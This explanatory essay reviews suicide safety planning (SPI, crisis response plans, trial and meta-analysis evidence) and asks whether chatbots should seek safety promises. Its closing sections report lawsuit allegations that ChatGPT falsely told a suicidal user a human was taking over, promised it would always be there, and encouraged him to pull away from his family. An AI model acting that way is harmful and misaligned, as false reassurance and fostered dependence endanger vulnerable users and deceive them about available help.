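The steps go from least to most demanding for the patient. Ruth can take a shower at any hour without anyone's help, and she does not have to tell anyone about her thoughts until the fourth step. Stanley and Brown also have patients try coping on their own first because even a short success may show them that they have some control over the urge. Ruth stops working through the steps as soon as the urge has eased enough.

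Patients can skip steps in the plan. Anyone who feels unable to stay safe, even for a short time, should go straight to emergency care, because working through the list first could delay help they need immediately. Patients can also leave out a step they dislike, since the plan should not become another burden.

The order is a clinical judgement, and other clinicians have chosen differently. Jobes and Chalker describe a related plan, part of a treatment called CAMS, that begins with means safety. Brown's training slides, *The Safety Plan Intervention for Reducing Suicide Risk*, report interviews with 100 veterans who had made safety plans. Of the 61 who had used their plans, 52% named people and places for distraction among the most helpful parts, 47% named people to ask for help, and only 27% named ways of coping alone. These answers suggest that a plan made up mainly of solitary activities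 would leave out what many patients find most useful. They don't show that the order is wrong, because an easy first step may be worth trying even if it often fails.

Stanley and Brown want the plan in the patient's own words because a clinician cannot know what will hold a particular patient's attention or which thoughts come before their crises. The clinician can make suggestions when the patient is stuck. *Context, Timing and Individualized Care*, a study of safety planning with patients, families and staff, found that people were more willing to use a plan that felt personal to them.

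### The crisis response plan

The crisis response plan (CRP), which Rudd and colleagues paired with their commitment to treatment statement, closely resembles SPI. It also starts with the patient telling the story of a crisis. The clinician then gives the patient an index card, on which the patient writes their warning signs, things they can do alone, reasons for living, people who can support them, and crisis services. The two read it through together, and the patient rates how likely they are to use it.

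Bryan tells clinicians to have the patient write the card by hand rather than fill in blanks on a printed form. He also suggests laminating it and keeping a photograph of it on a phone. *Crisis Response Plan* (2020), a card from the US Defense Department's Psychological Health Center of Excellence, partly departs from this advice because its headings are already printed.

A CRP does not list people who can distract the patient separately from people who can help, and it leaves out means safety. In *Suicide Safety Planning*, Moscardini, Hill and colleagues (2020) write that therapists who use the CRP in brief cognitive behavioural therapy discuss means safety separately, straight afterwards. They suggest that clinicians who are short of time, or uncomfortable discussing means safety, may prefer the CRP. But if those clinicians never discuss it, their patients miss a part of safety planning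 that Stanley and Brown consider essential.

Reasons for living are an optional seventh step in SPI. Bryan and colleagues tested what they add by giving some soldiers a standard card without them, others an enhanced card with them, and a third group a contract for safety. *Effect of Crisis Response Planning on Patient Mood and Clinician Decision Making* (Bryan, Mintz, Clemans and colleagues, 2017) compared how the 97 soldiers felt just before and just after the session. On a scale from 0 to 100, the urge to kill themselves fell by about five points with either card and rose by about two with the contract. Hope rose by 16 points with the enhanced card, 9 with the standard card and 6 with the contract. The two cards did not differ in their effect on later suicide attempts.

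### Why a plan might help

The soldiers' moods changed before any of them had used a card in a crisis, so part of the benefit may come from making the plan. The usual explanation, however, is that the plan helps later, during a crisis.

A safety plan is based on the observation that suicidal crises pass. According to Brown's slides, only minutes separate the thought from the attempt for some patients. Someone who gets through the peak without acting is in less danger afterwards, even if none of their problems has changed. So a podcast can be a sensible entry on Ruth's plan, although it won't help with her debts.

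People also find it harder to solve problems in a crisis. At two in the morning Ruth may not think of Denise, or may decide that Denise would mind being called. With a plan, she has already decided, on a calmer day and with help, that she can call Denise. Brown compares this to "stop, drop and roll", the fire-safety drill that people practise until they can do it without thinking.

Some evidence suggests that a plan helps more when people remember it. A later analysis of Bryan's trial found that soldiers who more often used the enhanced card had larger falls in suicidal ideation, but this depended on how well they could recall what was on it. The plan may have worked because they remembered it, or soldiers who were already recovering may have found it easier to remember and use.

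If rehearsal matters, many patients get too little of it. In a survey by Moscardini and colleagues, 119 people who write safety plans with patients reported practising the plan in the session only 46% of the time on average. Even a familiar plan may be too long. Veterans advising the project described in *Suicide Prevention by Peers Offering Recovery Tactics (SUPPORT) for US Veterans* said a full page was hard to use in a crisis. They wanted something pocket-sized, with perhaps only their main reason for living and the person they would call.

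### Plans in ordinary practice

The clinicians in Moscardini's survey said they included individual coping skills about 95% of the time. But the entries patients and clinicians write are often too vague to help. For *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings*, Donnelly, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected 266 plans from 61 clinics in New York State. Trained raters had scored each entry for how specific and personal it was. For example, "moody" counts as a general warning sign and "clenched fists" as a highly specific one.

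| Part of the plan | No real answer | General | Somewhat specific | Highly specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 5% | 18% | 39% | 39% |
| Coping alone | 6% | 45% | 30% | 20% |
| Means safety | 29% | 37% | 25% | 10% |
| Reasons for living | 8% | 6% | 70% | 15% |

Almost every line for coping alone was filled in, but nearly half of the answers were general. The entries for means safety were worse, and about two-thirds were missing or general. The raters saw only the written plans, so clinicians may have discussed details that nobody wrote down. But a patient who needs the plan in the middle of the night has only the written version. The clinics were taking part in a suicide prevention project, so their plans may have been better than average.

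Emergency departments often provide less than a full plan. Foster and colleagues cite a survey of 513 nursing directors in which only 15% said their department routinely provided every recommended element. Most (79%) gave patients a list of professionals or agencies to contact, and 52% helped them recognise warning signs. Fewer than half routinely provided any of the other elements. Many patients therefore leave with little more than a referral, which SPI was meant to improve on.

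Brown warns that staff who write many plans can get bored and start treating the plan as one more form to complete. His example of an inadequate plan lists "my children" as a warning sign and a local bar as a place for distraction. On the hospital worksheet reproduced by Schuster and colleagues, patients circle ready-made activities, including drinking water and eating a healthy snack, which they could do without thinking about their own crises. But the worksheet also includes questions that a hurried clinician is likely to skip, about what might prevent patients from following the plan and where they will keep it. SPI uses a printed form too, so the quality of a plan depends mainly on the conversation that goes with it.

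Better safety plans are associated with better outcomes. Brown's slides cite one study in which higher-quality plans were followed by fewer psychiatric hospitalisations, and another in which patients who listed people and places for distraction were less likely to harm themselves or attempt suicide later. Neither finding shows that better plans caused these outcomes, because patients who have friends to list and the energy to describe their warning signs may already be at lower risk.

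## How good is the evidence that safety plans prevent suicide attempts?

Most studies comparing adults who made a safety plan with similar adults who did not have found fewer suicide attempts among those with a plan. The reduction is probably smaller than the most quoted figures, which range from 43% to 76%. Most of the studies tested a plan together with something else, usually phone calls over the following weeks or months. Nobody has yet shown that planning reduces deaths by suicide, or that a plan on its own helps adolescents.

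### A plan against a contract

The most direct comparison of a plan with a no-suicide contract is a trial by Bryan and colleagues at Fort Carson, an Army base in Colorado. It enrolled 97 soldiers who had come for an emergency mental health appointment and had either thought about suicide in the past week or ever attempted it. A computer assigned 32 to a contract, 32 to a standard crisis response plan, and 33 to a plan that added reasons for living. The same four social workers delivered all three. The soldiers knew only that they would get one of three numbered "crisis response plans", and the interviewer who phoned them over the next six months did not know which one they had received.

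Every soldier received a risk assessment, a sympathetic conversation, a list of crisis numbers and a referral. In the contract group, social workers also asked whether the soldier would be able to stay safe if they went home that day, and were told to listen without suggesting ways of coping. Their question was closer to Drye's original than to the signed forms that critics attacked. The trial therefore compared planning against listening plus a question about safety, and it provides little evidence about the effects of making patients on a ward sign a promise.

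Eight soldiers attempted suicide within six months. Five had contracts, one had a standard plan and two had enhanced plans. One of the two with enhanced plans died. Allowing for soldiers who dropped out, the researchers estimated that 5% of those with plans and 19% of those with contracts attempted suicide.

The hazard ratio was 0.24, meaning that soldiers with safety plans attempted suicide at about a quarter of the rate of soldiers with contracts, a reduction of 76%. The rate here, called the hazard, is how quickly soldiers who have not yet attempted suicide go on to do so, and the hazard ratio is the rate in the safety plan group divided by the rate in the contract group. The 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.06 to 0.96, so the true reduction could be as large as 94% or as small as 4%.

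There were only eight attempts, so one more could have changed the result. If a fourth soldier with a plan had attempted suicide, the hazard ratio would have been about 0.3 and its interval would have reached roughly 1.2, past 1, which means no difference. Twenty-five soldiers dropped out of the follow-up, three times as many as attempted suicide, although Bryan and colleagues found no sign that this had biased the result. The groups also differed somewhat at the start. In the contract group, 41% had attempted suicide at least twice before, compared with 26% of those who made plans, and the contract group's suicidal thoughts were slightly more severe. When the researchers adjusted for this severity, the hazard ratio rose to 0.29 and its interval, 0.06 to 1.18, included 1.

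Bryan and colleagues had planned to enrol 360 soldiers, but a review board suspended the trial for a year after staff changes. They had calculated that they needed 360 to compare the two kinds of plan and 96 to compare plans with contracts. For the second figure, they seem to have assumed far more attempts than took place. If 19% of people with contracts attempt suicide, a trial needs more than 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a plan that halves that rate. A trial of 97 can reach statistical significance only if it happens to find a very large difference, so its estimate of the benefit is probably too high.

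The trial also cannot show that contracts do harm. The gap between the groups would be the same if plans helped and contracts did nothing, or if plans did nothing and contracts made things worse. There was no sign of harm in the contract group, whose average score for suicidal thoughts fell from 17 to 8 within a month. But people who seek help in a crisis often improve anyway, so the contract may not have contributed to the fall.

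### Plans with follow-up calls

In 2018, Stanley, Brown and their colleagues published a much larger study of SPI, covering 1,640 veterans who had come to emergency departments because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. At some hospitals, staff made a plan with each patient and then phoned every week until the patient started outpatient treatment, about four calls on average. Other hospitals gave their usual care. Over six months, about 3% of the veterans with plans and 5.3% of the others attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour. If the plans and calls caused the whole difference, staff would need to treat about 44 veterans to prevent suicidal behaviour in one.

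The veterans with plans and calls also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment, as Foster and colleagues note. They wrongly describe the study as a randomised trial. Whether a veteran got a plan depended on which hospital they went to, so the hospitals' patients, staff or local services may explain part of the difference.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has required its emergency departments to make safety plans with patients at risk of suicide since late 2018. Dams, Kinnard and colleagues (2025) studied the records of patients whom staff had screened as at risk. Those who made a plan had 26% lower odds of dying from any cause within a year, but were no more likely to attend a mental health appointment within 30 days. The study did not examine suicide deaths separately. Most veterans die of other causes, which safety plans are not designed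 to prevent, so a difference this large suggests that the patients who made plans were healthier or better cared for to begin with.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports one called SPIRIT, which recruited 800 people from jails in Rhode Island and Michigan. All had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent in the past month. The analysis covers the 655 who were then released. They were at very high risk. Most (89%) had attempted suicide before, half of them within the past 30 days, and 85% had recent problems with alcohol or drugs.

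Both groups received the jail's standard care, with a year of monitoring and emergency referrals if needed. One group also made a safety plan in jail with a community clinician, who was supposed to phone them at least four times in the six months after release. Almost everyone in that group made the plan, but only 27% had four or more calls, and the average was just over two.

Weinstock and colleagues counted "suicide events", which included attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicide-related hospital stays, and deaths by suicide. The group with plans and calls had 1.82 events per person per year, 42% fewer than the 3.11 in the standard care group. Attempts alone were 55% lower, at 1.06 per person per year compared with 2.35. Chance would be very unlikely to produce differences this large. However, these figures are averages, and the raw counts show where the difference came from.

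| Suicide events in the year after release | Standard care (313 people) | Plan and calls (342 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| One | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Two to nine | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Ten or more | 8.6% | 3.5% |

About the same share of each group had no events, and the time to the first event did not differ significantly. The clearest difference is in the last row, where 27 people with standard care had ten or more events, compared with 12 people with plans. If such people had been as common in the standard-care group as in the group with plans, the standard-care group would have had about 16 fewer of them. If those 16 people had 25 events each, which is an invented figure, they would account for nearly the whole gap between the averages.

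Weinstock and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit came from people with many events. To check whether extreme cases had distorted the result, they capped the highest counts at the 95th percentile, and the result barely changed. About 6% of all participants had ten or more events, so the cap must have been at least ten. The check rules out distortion by a few extremely high counts, but the result still depends on a small group of people.

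Safety planning with follow-up calls may therefore reduce how often people in repeated crisis attempt suicide, without making much difference to whether someone attempts it at all. This would still be valuable, since every attempt can be fatal. An earlier American study, ED-SAFE, found a milder version of the same pattern. It tested a combination of screening, a safety plan that patients filled in themselves, and phone calls. According to Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017), about 20% fewer people attempted suicide than with usual treatment, and there were about 30% fewer attempts.

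SPIRIT was too small to show an effect on deaths. Sixteen people died in the year after release. Three of the deaths were recorded as suicides, and ten had no determined manner of death.

Weinstock and colleagues also tried to find out how the plans and calls worked. They measured participants' use of outpatient treatment, their confidence that they could cope with suicidal urges, and their sense of belonging. If the intervention worked by getting people into treatment, for example, the gap between the groups should shrink once the analysis takes treatment into account. The researchers did not count a change of less than 10% as meaningful. Coping explained 9.2% of the effect on suicide events, belonging 5.3%, and treatment none. Together, the three explained only about 10%.

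The trial gives good evidence that the package reduced repeated suicidal behaviour, but hardly any about why. The interviews were months apart, so they may have missed what people did during a crisis. The benefit may also have come from something the researchers did not measure, such as knowing that a familiar clinician would ring.

### What the studies show together

*Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) combined six studies with a total of 3,536 adults. People with safety plans were 43% less likely to attempt or die by suicide than people without them (relative risk 0.57, confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). An estimated 16 people would need a plan for one of them to avoid suicidal behaviour.

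The six studies tested quite different things:

| Study | What the plan group received | How people came to get a plan | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2013 | Postcard with coping steps and crisis contacts, after case management | By national identity number | 0.52 (0.29–0.94) |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Three sessions, a written plan and two years of letters | At random | 0.31 (0.12–0.80) |
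| Taiwan, 2016 | Coping card with six weeks of training | By national identity number | 0.09 (0.005–1.63) |
| Bryan and colleagues, 2017 | Crisis response plan, standard or enhanced | At random | Standard 0.20 (0.02–1.88); enhanced 0.39 (0.07–2.26) |
| ED-SAFE, 2017 | Screening, self-completed plan and calls | By when they came to hospital | 0.80 (0.63–1.02) |
| Stanley and colleagues, 2018 | SPI and calls | By hospital | 0.57 (0.35–0.95) |

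Nuij and colleagues judged four of the six studies to be at high risk of bias. In the Taiwanese postcard study, the figures for the plan group include only people who had read their postcard. People who read their post after a suicide attempt may well be in a better state than those who don't, so leaving out the others undoes much of the benefit of assigning people to groups. Only the Swiss study had a low risk of bias, and it tested a short course of therapy with years of letters, which is much more than a safety plan.

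Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which makes a treatment look better than it is. Nuij and colleagues found signs of this. The studies with more than 500 participants had a combined relative risk of 0.69, compared with 0.29 for the smaller ones. When they used a statistical method to fill in three apparently missing studies, the overall relative risk rose to 0.71. A reduction of about 30% is therefore a better guess than 43%. At that rate, about 25 people would need a plan for one of them to benefit.

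SPIRIT came out after this meta-analysis, and adding it would lower the estimated benefit, even though it found a 55% reduction in attempts. Nuij and colleagues counted how many people attempted suicide, not how many attempts they made. In SPIRIT, 38% of people with standard care and 34% of people with plans attempted suicide at least once, which gives a relative risk of about 0.90.

Foster and colleagues cite a trial in eight emergency departments, in which suicides and suicide-related visits fell by 43% after staff began to screen more patients and make more safety plans. Because both changed together, the fall can't be attributed to safety plans alone. *Safety planning interventions to address suicidality in adults*, a systematic review from 2026, found 20 studies, ten of them randomised. The studies generally favoured planning, but they measured different outcomes in different ways, and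 only three drew on a theory of why a plan should work. Stallman and Allen had earlier found no trials that met their criteria, so reviewers' conclusions depend a lot on which studies they include.

Official recommendations add little to this evidence, because many of them came first. Nuij and colleagues note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the American Suicide Prevention Resource Center already recommended safety planning as best practice, largely because clinicians believed in it. (The British institute has since replaced the guideline they cite.)

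Many of the researchers also have a stake in the result. Bryan and Rudd earn money from training clinicians in suicide risk management and crisis response plans. Brown helped develop SPI and co-authored both the 2018 study and SPIRIT. This makes studies by other teams more valuable, though it doesn't make these findings wrong, and the interviewers in SPIRIT did not know who had a plan.

### Studies that found no benefit

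One such study, *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* (Madsen, Erlangsen and colleagues, 2023), evaluated a programme at a psychiatric centre in Copenhagen. Before each patient left hospital, a member of the outpatient team made a safety plan with them. The two met again within a week, preferably at the patient's home, and the team encouraged relatives to take part. The researchers matched 7,604 discharges from this centre with 7,604 similar ones from four neighbouring centres.

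Over six months, there were 298 suicide attempts after discharge from the Copenhagen centre and 272 after discharge from the other centres. The odds ratio was 1.10 (interval 0.89 to 1.35), so a large benefit across all patients is unlikely. Fourteen patients from the Copenhagen centre and 11 from the other centres died by suicide, too few to show a difference.

This is the largest of these studies, but it has limits as a test of safety planning. The centre offered the programme to patients whatever their risk of suicide, and nearly two-thirds of the discharges were of people with no recorded attempt. The comparison also included patients who did not take part in the programme. For about half the study period, patients with depression or bipolar disorder could not take part because they were in another research project, but excluding these patients from the analysis did not reveal a benefit.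 The result indicates that adding a plan and one visit to ordinary hospital discharge may achieve much less than the trials suggest.

A Scottish pilot trial also found no difference, but it was too small to tell us much. *SAFETEL* (O'Connor, Smillie and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 120 people in hospital after a suicide attempt to receive either usual care alone (40 people) or usual care plus a safety plan and up to five phone calls (80 people). Over six months, the rate of return to hospital for self-harm was 1.10 times as high in the group with plans. The uncertainty interval was 0.48 to 2.50, so the plan could have halved the rate or more than doubled it. The trial was designed to test whether a full-scale study was practical, and the researchers concluded that it was.

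SAFETEL also measured whether people used their plans, which most of the larger studies did not. Of the 78 who made one, 59% said they had used it at least once during the weeks of follow-up calls. Almost half changed their plan in that time, most often the list of things to do alone and the list of people to ask for help. One participant found the plan hard to write because the suggestions did not necessarily help them and they had few people to rely on at the time.

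### Adolescents

Nuij and colleagues combined only studies of adults. Their findings may not apply to teenagers, who depend on parents and may have less control over where they go and whom they see.

*Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics*, found no significant link between safety planning alone and less suicidal ideation, self-harm, suicide attempts or return visits. This result comes from *Study investigates efficacy of safety planning interventions for suicide prevention*, a summary by SickKids, the Toronto children's hospital that led the review. The version of the abstract reposted online describes one effect as non-significant but gives an interval that excludes zero, so that figure is not safe to quote.

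A non-significant result does not prove that safety planning fails. Foster and colleagues point out that studies of young people in emergency departments have been small and often weakly designed. In one trial they describe, 92% of young people received follow-up care after a family crisis intervention that included a safety plan, compared with 76% after usual care. Getting a teenager into treatment may be worthwhile even if the plan alone does little. They also report that young people who were less confident about using parts of their plan, such as calling a crisis line, were more likely to attempt suicide later. Plans might work better if clinicians built that confidence, but low confidence may simply be a sign of greater distress.

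### Why attempts might fall when thoughts do not

Nuij and colleagues found fewer attempts among adults with plans but no significant change in suicidal thoughts. In SPIRIT, people with plans had suicidal thoughts in about ten weeks of the year, compared with about thirteen for people with standard care, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Fewer attempts without a clear drop in suicidal thoughts seems odd if attempts begin with those thoughts.

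A safety plan, however, is mainly meant to affect what someone does once the thoughts have come. Ruth may still sit up at two in the morning thinking that she can't fix her problems, but now she rings Denise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people each have ten suicidal crises in a year and that one crisis in 50 leads to an attempt, making 20 attempts in total. If safety plans halve the chance that a crisis leads to an attempt, there will be ten. The group will still have 1,000 crises, so a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts might show no improvement.

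When researchers measure suicidal thoughts may also matter. These thoughts can come and go within hours, and Nuij and colleagues suggest that an early improvement could have faded by the time researchers asked months later. At Fort Carson, the soldiers' urge to kill themselves fell slightly during the session. Over six months, suicidal thoughts declined faster among soldiers with plans than among those with contracts, though not steadily. At three months, soldiers with standard plans had a slightly higher average score for suicidal thoughts than those with contracts.

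It is also possible that plans do reduce suicidal thoughts but the studies were too small to show it. Only three of the six studies in the meta-analysis measured suicidal thoughts, in a total of 283 people. Their average effect was fairly large and favoured planning, but the results varied so much that the interval ran from no effect to a very large one. It is therefore uncertain whether planning reduces suicidal thoughts.

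Anyone testing a chatbot that helps users write safety plans will face the same difficulty. Asking users about suicidal thoughts is much easier than counting suicide attempts, but it could miss the main benefit, which is fewer attempts.

### Which parts of planning matter

Most of the trials compared a whole package with usual care, so they can't show which part produced the effect. A few studies have varied one part at a time.

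Lohani, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration matters*, tested how much the clinician's involvement adds. They recruited 82 adults online who had recently thought about suicide or had attempted it in the past, and met them by video. Half went through a standard interview about their suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The other half told the story of their most recent crisis while the clinician listened and asked what happened next. Within each half, some people then filled in a safety plan form mostly by themselves, and others wrote a crisis response plan with the clinician. For two weeks before and two weeks after the session, their phones prompted them three times a day to rate their suicidal thoughts.

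| How the session began | How they made the plan | Approximate fall in suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Told their story | Filled in a form | 23% |
| Told their story | Wrote it with the clinician | 18% |
| Standard interview | Wrote it with the clinician | 11% |
| Standard interview | Filled in a form | 9% |

Telling the story was associated with a larger fall, whichever plan came next. How people made the plan made no significant difference. Lohani and colleagues suggest that going back over a crisis may help people recognise their own warning signs and may be helpful in itself. If so, some of a safety plan's apparent benefit may come from the conversation before it.

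Only 66 people completed this study, and it did not measure suicide attempts. Every group made some kind of plan, so the study can't show how much suicidal thoughts would have eased without one. The people who filled in a form also had a clinician who explained it, answered questions and checked the result, so the study does not show that a form alone is enough.

Only one trial, at Fort Carson, has properly tested discussing reasons for living. Soldiers who discussed them felt more hopeful immediately afterwards, but two of them attempted suicide, compared with one soldier who had a standard plan. Three attempts are too few to detect even a large difference between the groups. Clinicians can cite the gain in hope as grounds for including reasons for living, but nobody knows whether doing so prevents attempts.

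Similarly, nobody has shown that the quick improvement in mood during a planning session leads to fewer suicide attempts. Lohani and colleagues cite several studies in which people whose suicidal thoughts eased rapidly were less likely to attempt suicide later, so a plan might protect people partly by making them feel better that day. But those people may have been at lower risk from the start.

The effect of follow-up is the hardest to separate from that of the plan because the two are so often provided together. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 narrative review, found that plans seemed to work better as part of a wider programme with calls or coordinated care than on their own. The Fort Carson trial is evidence against this, since it found one of the largest differences even though its soldiers had no supportive calls. Comparing separate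 studies like this is unreliable because they also differ in patients, usual care and size.

The calls probably matter, because a caller can help someone to change a plan that isn't working, arrange treatment, or notice that they are in danger. People in SAFETEL valued having someone to talk to in the days and weeks after a suicide attempt, and they praised the researchers' patience and lack of judgement. Some said the plan itself had helped them hold off suicidal thoughts. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would have to assign people at random to a plan, calls, both or neither. None of the main studies of planning did this, so their results apply most safely to plans that another person helps to write and then follows up.

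## Should a chatbot ask for a promise, or make one?

Chatbots learn to write from human text, in which many friends, relatives and clinicians ask someone to promise to stay safe. Chatbots may well sometimes ask for the same promise. It is unclear how often this happens, and a study can easily miss it. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) used an automated judge to label about 100,000 chatbot replies to posts about suicide and self-harm. The labels covered whether each reply refused, referred the writer elsewhere, named the risk or invited more conversation. There was no label for asking for a promise, so the results can't show whether any reply did so.

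The experience with no-suicide contracts is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but it is relevant because the words would be much the same.

### Three ways of asking

Suppose Ruth had been writing to a chatbot at two in the morning. It could sound caring while asking her for a promise ("Promise me you won't hurt yourself"), a judgment about her own safety ("Can you keep yourself safe tonight?") or a plan ("What will you do if it gets worse?").

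The first is a short no-suicide contract. Ruth can satisfy it by typing two words, whether or not she means them. If she won't, a clinician can stay with her or arrange more help. A chatbot can do little except ask again, which puts it in the position of Kroll's crisis-line counsellors, who could not end a call until the caller promised. Kroll thought a refusal could be a useful warning, but it is useful only to someone who can act on it.

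Asking "Can you keep yourself safe tonight?" can be a legitimate part of assessing risk. It resembles what the Fort Carson social workers asked soldiers in the contract group. Goel and colleagues worked with clinicians to write a protocol in which a chatbot ends every reply to a user in crisis by similarly asking whether they are safe right now and whether they can contact one of the supports it has just named. For users one level below crisis, the chatbot asks directly about safety, for example whether they have had thoughts of ending their life.

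Such questions are worth asking if the chatbot's next reply depends on the answer. If Ruth says "I'm not sure", the chatbot should urge her to get help now. A "yes" is harder to handle because it is easy to type and may not be true. If the chatbot says it is glad and changes the subject, it has used the question like a no-suicide contract. Asking what would help her stay safe until morning lets it keep finding out how she is. Developers could test this by having simulated users answer "yes" and reading the model's next reply. Goel and colleagues studied single replies to posts, so their results don't cover that follow-up.

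Ruth has to give more than a yes when the chatbot asks, "What will you do if it gets worse?" If she writes "I don't know", the chatbot can tell that she has no plan for coping and ask who might be awake to talk. She also hasn't made a promise that she could later break and feel she must hide breaking. But an open question is harder to answer than a yes-or-no question when she may be struggling to think, and someone in immediate danger needs emergency help first.

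At its crisis level, the protocol forbids coping exercises and problem-solving and limits replies to about 150 words. When the chatbot has to judge the level itself, it treats any expressed thought of suicide or wanting to die as a crisis. Someone who mentions a passing wish to be dead would therefore get emergency numbers and a question about safety, but no help planning what to do later that night.

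### Which objections apply to software

The objection that a promise ends the inquiry too early is stronger for chatbots. A clinician who accepts a promise can still notice that the patient is agitated, or phone the next day. A chatbot usually has only the text, so if it stops asking, it has almost no other way to judge the risk.

A user's promise could also be falsely reassuring. A model writes each reply based on the conversation so far, so an earlier "I promise" might lead it to treat the danger as over. A human reviewer deciding whether to alert a trusted contact might be reassured too. Developers could test both possibilities by adding a promise to otherwise identical conversations and comparing the results.

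A chatbot can't keep anyone in hospital, so its users don't face the strongest pressure to agree to a no-suicide contract. But some chatbots can end the conversation, and some products can alert a parent or friend. A teenager who wants to prevent an alert has much the same reason to promise as a patient who wants to leave hospital.

The argument about concealment is weaker for chatbots, because the user has no clinician to disappoint and can close the window and start again. Goel and colleagues note that people turn to chatbots partly because the replies seem non-judgemental. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and says it is proud of the user may lose some of this advantage, because the user may start to care about its approval.

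Asking for a promise also has weaker benefits when a chatbot does it. Those benefits probably came from a clinician who cared enough to ask and could help the patient keep the agreement, and a chatbot offers less care and less help. In the one trial that compared a contract with a plan, the plan did better. So a chatbot has little reason to ask for a promise when it could ask what the person will do to stay safe.

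### Terms of use

ChatGPT's users have already made a promise similar to a no-suicide contract. The terms of use require them to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which OpenAI says prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes this from OpenAI's answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025.

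In that answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The argument about the terms was a further defence. Futurism reported that OpenAI argued Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death, to the extent that the death had any identifiable cause.

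The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm sensibly gives the company grounds to refuse requests for instructions. Misuse is also an ordinary defence in product lawsuits. But as a promise from a suicidal person, the rule is even more one-sided than a no-suicide contract. The user accepts it when opening an account, probably without reading it and perhaps years before any crisis, and nobody asks how they are or offers them treatment.

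If the rule covers talking about suicidal thoughts as well as seeking help to act on them, Ruth can keep it only by hiding her thoughts from ChatGPT. By contrast, a patient keeps Rudd's commitment to treatment by speaking openly about suicide. Reading the rule this broadly would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's efforts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

OpenAI's filing also listed "unforeseeable use" among its defences. A month earlier, the company had published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The estimate came after Adam's death, so it does not prove what OpenAI could have foreseen before then, but such use is clearly foreseeable now.

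The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate from Texas who died by suicide in July 2025, are also suing OpenAI and have tried to rule out the argument in advance. In Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), they argue that any user agreement between OpenAI and their son is void because it violates public policy and is unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists both the Raine and Shamblin suits. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is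 whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

The older court decisions on no-suicide contracts gave little weight to a patient's promise, but they concerned clinicians who had a duty to treat the patient, so they are at most a loose guide to how a court will treat a chatbot's terms of use.

### "A human is taking over"

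A clinician may become less watchful after a patient promises not to attempt suicide. A chatbot that promises help creates a different risk, because the user may rely on help that isn't coming.

According to Lanier Law Firm's complaint, ChatGPT told Shamblin on 4 July 2025 that it was "letting a human take over from here", someone trained for such moments, and asked him to wait. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became very heavy. It then encouraged him to keep talking to it. His parents allege that the message appeared five more times on the night he died, only once with the 988 crisis line number, and that ChatGPT didn't alert anyone.

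These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit, and no suicide has a single cause. The complaint itself describes anxiety, depression, earlier suicidal thoughts and worry about finding work. But its account of what ChatGPT wrote draws on saved conversations. The Express Tribune (2025) reports that CNN reviewed about 70 pages of the last conversation and thousands of earlier messages.

It is less clear where the message came from. The model may have made it up, imitating customer-service chats in which a person does take over, or a separate safety system may have inserted wording that someone at OpenAI had written. ChatGPT's explanation that the message was automatic doesn't settle this, because chatbots can be wrong about how they work. OpenAI could simply have deleted a fixed message, but it would have to train the model not to make one up.

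A false handoff can do harm in two ways. Someone who believes help is coming has less reason to call a crisis line or a friend, and the most dangerous part of a crisis may last only minutes. A false offer also gives anyone who discovers it a reason to doubt the next one, even a real one. If the complaint is accurate, Shamblin had known for three weeks that the message was false when it appeared again. Nobody can know whether a true message would have changed what happened.

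Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that made such handoffs in early 2026, so a general-purpose chatbot that announced one was probably wrong. The staff who review conversations for ChatGPT's trusted contact feature don't take over the chat either.

### Always being there

ChatGPT also told Shamblin repeatedly that it would always be there for him. In June 2025 it wrote "i'm not goin anywhere", one of many such messages that Lanier Law Firm quotes. His parents call this a promise of constant availability that no human could match. They allege that ChatGPT also encouraged him to withdraw from his family. When Shamblin felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, for example, it told him he didn't owe anyone his presence.

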